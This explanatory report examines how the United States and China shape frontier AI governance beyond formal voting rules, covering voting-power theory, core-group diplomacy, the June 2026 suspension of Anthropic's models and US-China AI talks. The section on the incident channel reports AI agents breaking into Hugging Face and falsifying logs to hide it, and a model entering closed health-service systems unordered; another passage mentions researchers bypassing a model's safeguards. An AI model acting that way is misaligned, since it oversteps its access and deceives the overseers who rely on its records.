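# Informal leadership by a few powers in frontier AI governance, and the formal rules around it

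## Formal rules, informal leadership and the states that matter most in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Governments discuss how to control it at summits, in the United Nations, in the European Union, at treaty conferences and in private talks between two governments. Some of these settings have formal rules on who may attend, propose, vote and block, and some have none. A few states, above all the United States and China, influence the results more than one would expect from the rules alone.

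In the week of 16 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In Geneva that same week, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and settled for a two-year process (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

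### Decision rules

The CCW works by consensus, meaning a decision passes without a vote if no participant formally objects. This is less demanding than unanimity, since a delegation that dislikes a text can stay silent and explain its reservations afterwards. But a single objection from even the smallest delegation blocks the text, and a state can often get wording removed just by letting others know it might object. Campaigners blame this rule for the slow pace in Geneva. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published a few days before the conference, Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress.

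The UN General Assembly gives each member state one vote. Important questions need a two-thirds majority and others a simple majority, and its resolutions are mostly recommendations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. That is enough states to win any vote in the Assembly, but they did not get a mandate to negotiate in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

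A qualified majority is a voting threshold higher than a simple majority. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, a law normally needs the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Large states therefore count for more, but no state can block a law alone, because a blocking minority must include at least four states.

A UN Security Council resolution on a substantive matter needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

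Some meetings, including the Shenzhen talks and the international AI summits, have no decision rule. At the summits, the host publishes a declaration and each state chooses whether to sign, so one state's refusal does not stop others from signing.

### Formal vetoes, de facto vetoes and agenda power

A formal veto is a written right to block a decision alone. Russia, for example, can defeat a draft sanctions resolution in the Security Council by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members are in favour. Consensus also lets a single state block a decision, but it gives every participant that power, so it does not single out any state as a leader.

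A de facto veto is the power to make an agreement fail or become pointless by staying out, without a formal right to block it. If every country except the United States capped the size of AI training runs, the cap would legally bind those countries but leave most of the world's largest training runs untouched.

Agenda power is control over who is invited, what participants discuss and which draft they work from. The government that hosts an AI summit, for example, draws up the guest list and usually circulates the first draft of the declaration.

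De facto vetoes are the hardest of these to observe. Unlike formal vetoes, which are recorded in the minutes, they often take effect before anyone has written a text, because negotiators drop ideas they expect a powerful state to reject. Whether a state has a de facto veto also depends on what the agreement is for. States can usefully promise one another to regulate how their own police forces use AI, even if the United States and China don't join. A limit on frontier development is different, largely because so much of that development happens in those two countries.

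### Where the chips, computing power and laboratories are

Building a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to run them in and people who know how to train models on them. The most detailed public counts of the chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates national shares of the AI computing power installed since 2022 from customs records, and includes the chips that China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by owner instead of location. An older Epoch AI estimate covers the performance of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. For models and money, the usual reference is Stanford University's annual AI Index, and The Next Web (2026) sets its figures for 2025 side by side.

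| What the figure counts | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI (US), Epoch AI (China) |
| Performance of GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
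| Notable AI models produced | 50 | 30 | 2025 | The Next Web |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 | The Next Web |

The five companies in the second row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. News reports often give a single figure for the United States and China together. For instance, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, credited Epoch with the estimate that the two countries control roughly 90% of AI computing infrastructure. That figure probably comes from the May 2025 shares, which add up to the same number. The October 2026 shares add up to about 82%, but the methods differ, so the drop is not good evidence that other countries have gained ground.

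China's share is harder to estimate, partly because of smuggling. Epoch estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have around 12%, fairly close to the customs-based figure. Cloud services add to the uncertainty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many of these systems can be rented remotely. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict that too.

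The chips come from even fewer places. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of total AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Huawei is China's main alternative. Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

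On hardware alone, China does not clearly belong in the same category as the United States. The argument for putting it there is mostly about models. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, and China's count of notable models doubled in 2025. If American laboratories accepted a limit and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese ones might soon catch up, and a US government that believes this has little reason to accept the limit. Bessent made a similar argument in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

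China's de facto veto over a frontier AI agreement looks real but weaker than the American one, and Washington has some ability to weaken it further. The 2.7% gap dates from before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it may have widened since. China also still depends in part on foreign chips, and the US government decides which American ones it may buy. The most advanced American chip that Chinese customers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, though Bessent said they were ordering few of them.

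No third state comes close. According to Epoch's data, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and France play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. Nolan describes France's Mistral as Europe's only frontier company and says its models lag behind American ones. France and the United Kingdom can veto a Security Council resolution on AI, but they could do little to undermine a limit on frontier development by refusing to join it. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, but the world's supply of AI chips depends on its factories.

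### The suspension of Mythos and Fable in June 2026

A state that hosts the leading laboratories can also act alone, without a meeting or a treaty. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use; Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular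 frontier model.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

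Other governments had no say in any of this. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council saw the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, while the department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request rather than under an order.

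How long this kind of power lasts is less clear. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to depend less on American AI later. Some Europeans have already started trying to reduce that dependence. Nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a law that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. After the order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Commission has not confirmed how it will finance the wider package, though, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the plans "very feeble". For the next few years at least, most countries that want the best models will probably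 have to get them from American companies, on whatever terms the US government allows.

### What the laboratories control

Governments do not control everything that matters either. The commitments Anthropic made when its models came back give some idea of what a laboratory has and a government lacks. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that government evaluators could test both before release. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It offered technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and a share of its computing power for government testing and research. This is one company's list, and the company had every reason to sound generous because it had just got its product back. Even so, the government would not have needed these offers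 if it already had the access, information, staff and computing power they covered.

The wider American arrangement was voluntary as well. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Information was a problem in the June dispute, which depended on the technical question of whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Officials spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Anthropic and Amazon before the controls ended.

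Laboratories therefore have influence of their own, mostly over the governments that host them. The subject here is states, because they sign treaties and cast votes, and because Anthropic complied at once with an order it thought mistaken. Laboratories matter here mainly when a government would need their models, information or staff to keep a promise to another government.

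## How influence can exceed votes

The United States holds about 17% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. That is enough to block a few major decisions that need an 85% majority, but ordinary lending decisions need only a simple majority. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone used the Fund's archives and interviews with its staff to study how the United States still manages to control it. Stone concluded that a weak executive board and a strong management leave open a back channel for American influence. Other scholars have found similar gaps between votes and influence in trade and security. Most explain these gaps by what a state can do without an agreement, or by who writes the text before the vote.

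### Measuring voting power

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) introduced the best-known measure of what a vote is worth. In this measure, the members of a committee join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member that turns the group from a losing one into a winning one is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

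Under unanimity, the last state to join is always pivotal. Each of n states comes last in the same number of orders, so each has an index of 1/n.

The UN Security Council, with its nine-vote threshold and five formal vetoes, works out very differently. An elected member is pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to pick those three, 8! ways to order the eight members who come earlier (8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1) and 6! ways to order the six who come later. Dividing by the 15! possible orders of the whole Council gives the elected member's index:

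84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members therefore have less than 2% of the voting power between them. The five permanent members have about 19.6% each, roughly 105 times as much as an elected member. Increasing the number of elected members from six to ten in 1965 did little to change this. According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, their combined share rose from 1.3% to just under 1.9%, but each one's share fell from 0.22% to 0.19%.

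These figures describe the Council only approximately. Felsenthal and Machover (2014) note that in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, while the usual calculation allows only votes for and against. Winter (1996), in *Voting and vetoing*, modelled the bargaining itself and got an even starker result. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing only its own strategy, members without a veto gain nothing. Roughly, this is because the permanent members need only four of the ten elected members, so they can replace any that ask for too much.

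The index reflects only the written rules, so Nauru would have the same index as the United States if it had a permanent seat. Measuring a de facto veto requires comparing what an agreement is worth with and without each state. The Shapley value, which uses the same mathematics, can do this. It gives each participant in a joint project a share of the project's worth equal to what that participant adds, averaged over every order in which the group could assemble.

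Suppose five states, A to E, negotiate a limit on frontier AI development that has value only if both A and B join. The Shapley value gives each state the value it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the five could join. All of the value appears when the later of A and B joins, which is A in half the orders and B in the other half, so A and B get one half each and C, D and E get nothing. If the five decide by unanimity, each has one fifth of the formal voting power. C can still refuse to sign, but A and B can then conclude the same agreement without C and lose nothing.

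### Outside options

A state's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail or it leaves them. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in which the parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains over their outside options as large as possible. When they are dividing a fixed amount that they all value in the same way, each party first receives the equivalent of its outside option, and they split the rest equally.

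In a simple example, three states, X, Y and Z, can share 12 units if they all agree. Without an agreement they would get 5, 3 and 0, which are their outside options and add up to 8. The agreement therefore adds 4 units, and each state gets a third of that on top of its outside option. X receives about 6.33, Y 4.33 and Z 1.33. With equal outside options they would have received 4 each. All three have the same right to refuse, so their shares differ only because of what each would get without an agreement. If X's outside option improved from 5 to 6, the shares would become 7, 4 and 1.

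Z at least gains something from this agreement. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argued that states can also end up worse off than before by voluntarily joining an international arrangement. He attributed this to "go-it-alone power", which some states have because they would benefit from the arrangement even if the others stayed out. Once they go ahead, the old situation no longer exists for anyone. In the three-state example, suppose X and Y can set up a smaller arrangement that gives them the same 5 and 3 as before but leaves Z 3 units worse off.

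| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside options, first case | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Shares of the agreement | 6.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Outside options if X and Y can harm Z | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Shares of the agreement | 7.33 | 5.33 | −0.67 |

Z now joins an agreement that leaves it worse off than before, because staying out would be worse still. Gruber's evidence came from European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). After the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988, Mexico had to compete in the American market with Canada, which had better terms. Mexico might have preferred a world without either agreement, but it could no longer choose that. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join international institutions, but disagreed with his explanations of why these institutions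 have multiplied and why states no longer band together against the strongest power.

An outside option can also weaken a formal veto. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a superpower able to act alone or with an ally can get other members to accept agreements they would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of what the superpower wanted most.

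In a simplified version, possible outcomes run from 0, which is no action, to 10, which is the superpower's ideal. A rival with a veto would like 2. If the superpower cannot act alone, the rival blocks anything above 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as no action is. Now suppose the superpower can reach 8 alone, but the drawbacks of acting alone make this only as good for it as a deal at 6. A deal between 6 and 8 then suits both of them, although the rival's written veto has not changed. If the rival thinks the threat is a bluff and holds out for 4, the superpower acts alone, and both end up worse off than with a deal at 7. Voeten likewise found that doubt about the outside option can lead to unilateral action that nobody wanted.

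Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied this argument to Syria. Russia had vetoed several Security Council resolutions on the Syrian war. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which the Council then endorsed. The sequence fits the argument well, but it doesn't prove that the threat moved Russia, which may have had its own reasons to want the weapons gone.

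### Why weaker states accept informal influence

Weaker states stay in organisations where powerful states can often get their way, and powerful states still grant them votes. Stone argues in his 2011 book, and more briefly in *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), that both do so because both gain from an unwritten exchange.

He distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result inside an organisation by going around its normal procedures, for instance by lobbying its managers or influencing its agenda. Structural power comes from having attractive outside options that would hurt other states if used, like the smaller arrangement that X and Y could set up at Z's expense. It works best when a state doesn't have to use its outside option, since leaving the organisation also means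 losing its benefits.

A state with good alternatives to an organisation can't credibly promise to obey a rule that seriously harms it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise, since leaving would hurt them more. So they let the leading power take temporary control when its interests are strongly affected. In return, they get a larger share of the formal votes than their size or wealth would justify, and those votes decide matters in ordinary times. The exchange can fail if interference is too easy, because the leading power then does it routinely and the weaker members lose their reason to stay. It can also fail if interfering does the leading power too much harm, usually through bad publicity, because that power may then lose interest in the organisation.

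How easily states can exert informal influence depends partly on an organisation's design. Stone expects the most informal influence where the executive has wide discretion, as at the IMF, and the least where judges decide, because judges must give legal reasons. He also expects more of it where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change quickly. His example is the European Union, where governments handle security policy less formally than trade.

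To test the theory, Stone used the Fund's own records of its loan conditions, which show which conditions borrowers met, which ones the Fund changed or waived, and when it suspended a programme. If he was right, the Fund should make exceptions to its rules when the United States pushes for them, but only for borrowers that matter to the United States and urgently need money. He also studied five crises in detail, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. He concluded that formal rules apply in ordinary times and informal power takes over when the stakes are high.

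Some scholars don't accept that power explains informal governance. In a set of papers introduced by Stone's 2013 article, Kleine examined how EU governments depart from the voting rules in their own treaties. She argued that they do it to accommodate a government with real political trouble at home while discouraging false claims of such trouble. On her account, informality in the EU owes little to the power of large states. The IMF is probably the better guide to an organisation with one dominant member, and the EU to one where several large states have to work together for decades.

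### Consensus in trade negotiations

Large economies can have more influence than small ones even under consensus, which should in principle protect weak states as much as strong ones. The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), have long decided by consensus, although the GATT's text mentioned only voting. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) found two kinds of bargaining among them. When governments open a round of trade negotiations, they mostly follow the rules, and the result benefits everyone roughly equally. When they close a round and write binding law, the largest economies use pressure unrelated to the decision rule, which Steinberg described as an invisible weighting of the process. The outcomes favour the powerful and may leave some members worse off.

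The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO in 1995, is an example. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and left the old GATT. A developing country that disliked the WTO's wider obligations, on subjects such as intellectual property, could not keep its guaranteed access to the two largest markets by staying in the old agreement. It was free to object, but it had lost the arrangement it wanted to keep, much like Z in the table.

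Steinberg also asked why the powerful members accept consensus at all, and answered that it produces information. The large economies learn from objections and complaints what the others can live with, and they use this when they set the agenda. He called the practice "organized hypocrisy", since it lets members profess the equality of states while they bargain according to power. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus gives members unequal influence because they differ in their ability to keep up a veto. A small exporter that holds out alone may face consequences in its next bilateral talks with Washington or Brussels.

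Informal weighting by power works less well when more countries are powerful. In the next round of trade talks, which began in Doha in 2001, Brazil, India and China led a group of developing countries that refused further liberalisation without reform of farm trade. The rich countries blocked that reform and the talks stalled. Governments with good alternatives then put their effort into bilateral and regional trade agreements. This is forum shifting, which means moving an issue to a body whose rules or membership suit the mover better.

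### Where the models fail

The five-state example assumes that an agreement is worthless unless A and B both join. Rules on police use of AI, for instance, can have value without them. Suppose that such rules provide 30% of the agreement's worth, with C, D and E each contributing 10%, and that the limit on frontier development provides the other 70%. The Shapley value then gives A and B 35% each and the other three 10% each. Either A or B can still ruin the most valuable part by staying out, but C, D and E would keep the value of the police rules.

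The models also leave out legitimacy. A government that could act alone often goes to the Security Council first, even though this takes time and exposes it to a veto. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* argues that governments do this because the Council's approval conveys information. Its members have varied interests, so when they support a coercive policy, foreign leaders and their publics learn something about the intentions behind it and its likely consequences, and become more willing to back it. For the same reason, a limit on AI that two governments designed for everyone else might meet more resistance than its terms deserved.

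Power also differs by issue. According to Stone, the United States remained the most important player in international finance because it issues the world's main reserve currency, but in trade it came to share its dominance with Europe and then with large developing countries. A state's weight in AI can likewise differ greatly from its weight elsewhere. Because negotiations often cover several subjects at once, a government with little influence over AI might get a concession by offering something on trade.

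The numbers are also hard to find. No one can say whether a country's outside option in AI talks is worth 5 or 3, and governments have good reason to exaggerate their own. So the examples are better at showing which way a change pushes the outcome than at predicting any particular deal.

### Informal organisations and groups

Powerful states can work outside organisations that give every member a vote. They can meet in bodies that don't hold votes, or settle matters privately and then bring the result to a formal body.

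Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, described a type of body that scholars had mostly ignored. An informal intergovernmental organisation is a group of states, such as the G7 group of seven rich democracies, that share expectations about a purpose and meet regularly but have no founding treaty or independent secretariat. For a later dataset, Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, narrowed the definition to groups of at least three states with high-level representatives and excluded those that operate inside formal organisations. They counted 149 such bodies since 1815, but warned that they had probably missed some because informal bodies leave few traces. Security is the main subject of 32% of them, compared with 4% of formal organisations. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, report that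 the number of informal bodies has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal organisations has grown only from 320 to 340.

Vabulas and Snidal think states prefer informal bodies for security because these let them cooperate without binding themselves, keep discussions confidential and change partners when circumstances shift. Their example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Participants decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise, and membership has grown sevenfold. Informal bodies can also get around a formal veto. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, point to the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, which 57 states and the EU formed after Russia's veto paralysed the Security Council in 2022.

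These explanations concern what informal bodies are good for. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, questioned whether usefulness is enough to explain why states create them, because states can disagree about which kind of body they want. Vabulas and Snidal left open in 2011 whether informal bodies favour the powerful. In a later article, *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, they found that established powers use these bodies to try to keep their privileges, while rising powers use them to press for a larger share.

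The history of the G7 supports the view that power matters a good deal. Stone writes that from the 1970s to the 1990s, its members controlled most of the votes in the IMF and conducted most of the world's trade, so they could usually get what they agreed among themselves adopted elsewhere. Within the group, the United States largely controlled the agenda and could gain leverage by threatening to take a subject to the G5, G10 or G20. When the United States decided to work mainly through the G20, the other G7 members could do little about it.

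Some groups form around a single conflict or text. Prantl (2005), in *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council*, argued that such groups let states escape the constraints of the Council and give a voice to countries with a stake in a conflict. As a result, the work of solving problems has increasingly moved outside the Council, which approves the solutions. Prantl's *The UN Security Council and Informal Groups of States* traces this shift in Namibia, El Salvador and Kosovo. On Kosovo, the foreign ministers of the G8 (the G7 and Russia) agreed on principles for a settlement in May 1999, and the Council attached them to its resolution a month later. The group on El Salvador is an exception to the pattern of leadership by a few powers. Its members, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela, had influence because they knew the parties and had some standing with both.

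### The four steps of a core group

An informal core group is a few states that agree on a text or position before or outside the formal procedure. Unlike the G7, it may exist for only one night. The clearest description comes from trade. *Reforming WTO Decision Making* describes a model of concentric circles, in which an inner circle negotiates, a larger circle hears the result, and the whole membership then decides by consensus. Including the choice of members, the process has four steps.

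The host or the strongest states usually start by selecting the group. It has to be small enough to reach agreement but include the states that could ruin the result by staying out. Whether other states get in depends on who wants them there. Italy owed its G7 seat to France, and Canada owed its seat to the United States.

The group then drafts in private, where governments can make concessions without a public record. In October 1991, SUNS (1991), a news service critical of the Uruguay Round process, reported that the head of the GATT had told the chairmen of seven negotiating groups to produce clean texts by the end of the month. The chairmen worked partly through closed consultations known as "green room" meetings. SUNS complained that the problems of developing countries were getting little attention in these meetings.

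The group then shows the draft to states that represent a region or bloc and to those most likely to object. These states can often change details and add a paragraph they need for domestic political reasons, but the central bargain is hard to reopen because the group's members have already traded concessions to reach it.

Finally, the group presents the text to the full membership for adoption. Delegations that had no part in the drafting usually see it late and must either accept it or take the blame for failure, and most accept it. Many WTO members, however, attacked this process at the Singapore conference in 1996, and again more publicly in Seattle in 1999. *Reforming WTO Decision Making* was especially concerned with cases where any inner circle would exclude a member that wants to be in it.

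The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 completed the first three steps, with some damage, but failed at the last. More than 190 parties to the UN climate convention attended, and they decided by consensus because they had never agreed on a voting rule. On the second day a draft by the Danish hosts leaked, which convinced many developing countries that others were writing the outcome without them. On the final day, leaders of between 25 and 30 countries worked on a short text. That evening President Barack Obama settled the hardest points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, without European Union leaders in the room. Obama announced the deal to the press before the full conference had seen it.

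The text, known as the Copenhagen Accord, reached the full conference in the middle of the night, and the Danish prime minister gave delegations an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua were among those that objected to both the procedure and the content. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, thought the accord's goal of keeping warming below 2°C was too weak for its survival, so it had little reason to fear being blamed for a failure. After hours of argument, the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, so the accord bound nobody and each state could choose whether to associate itself with it.

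Although the objectors had blocked formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, the United States and China submitted emissions pledges under it within weeks, and well over a hundred countries eventually associated themselves with it. A year later in Cancún, the parties put most of its content into formal decisions. Bolivia objected again, and this time the chair ruled that one country could not prevent a consensus.

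## The US-China talks on superintelligence

The United States and China now negotiate on AI with only each other, and no treaty, secretariat or voting rule governs their talks. At the Copenhagen climate conference, they settled the last points with three other governments and then needed some 190 to adopt the result. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

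The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, although researchers usually use that term for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Despite the name, the talks are mostly about existing models and the ones that will soon follow them.

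### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and published no joint statement. The American side raised what it saw as Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology, as it still does.

That November, President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little change from either country, since the United States already had such a policy and there was no sign that China planned to leave the decision to a machine. But it was a new commitment for China. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made it, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same that spring. The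 two leaders set up no process for verifying the promise or building on it, and Biden left office two months later.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he wanted to start from American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. On this view, the United States can safely negotiate because it is comfortable with the alternative, which is to keep competing while ahead.

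But the lead also limits what the talks can achieve. A government that thinks it is winning has little reason to accept limits. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out after the September summit, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the gap. Beijing is also unlikely to adopt rules that an American minister has already described as American values.

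### Two accounts of the September summit

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit to prepare for it. His counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations. The two teams discussed AI during their regular economic and trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Chinese reports treat this as the first round of a new dialogue.

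Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi sounded more cautious at the White House. He spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Each government then published its own account, the White House on 25 September and China's State Council a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

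| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two accounts differ mainly in the term they use. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials have kept saying "AI", including a foreign ministry spokesman three days after the summit and Xi in Shenzhen.

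It probably doesn't matter much what the two governments call the technology, as long as they mean the same thing. But the disagreement shows a weakness of informal talks. In a body with formal rules, the members adopt one text and can later point to its wording. Here each government writes its own record, so if one claims an agreement that is missing from the other's record, they have no common document to settle the matter.

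The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel is for

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the intrusion. OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. Nobody had ordered either intrusion. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and would have to guess whether the American government was behind it.

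The channel is meant to remove some of that guesswork. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone." Christopher LaRoche made a similar comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called the channel a step in the right direction. But he warned that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning, and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

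An AI hotline is harder to design than a nuclear one. Governments know when they have launched a missile, but if an AI agent escapes, the company that runs it may be the first to learn of it, and the government may not know at all. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would therefore first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and both would probably need technical staff to handle this.

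The threshold for a warning could fall in very different places. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American laboratory found that one of its agents had got into a Chinese university's servers but damaged nothing, it would have to give a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and would have both leaders told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

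The most demanding proposal comes from the Chinese side. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share, with consequences for a side that fails to report. This goes well beyond anything American officials have described in public. The account said it had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, but its list isn't necessarily the official position.

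As of mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

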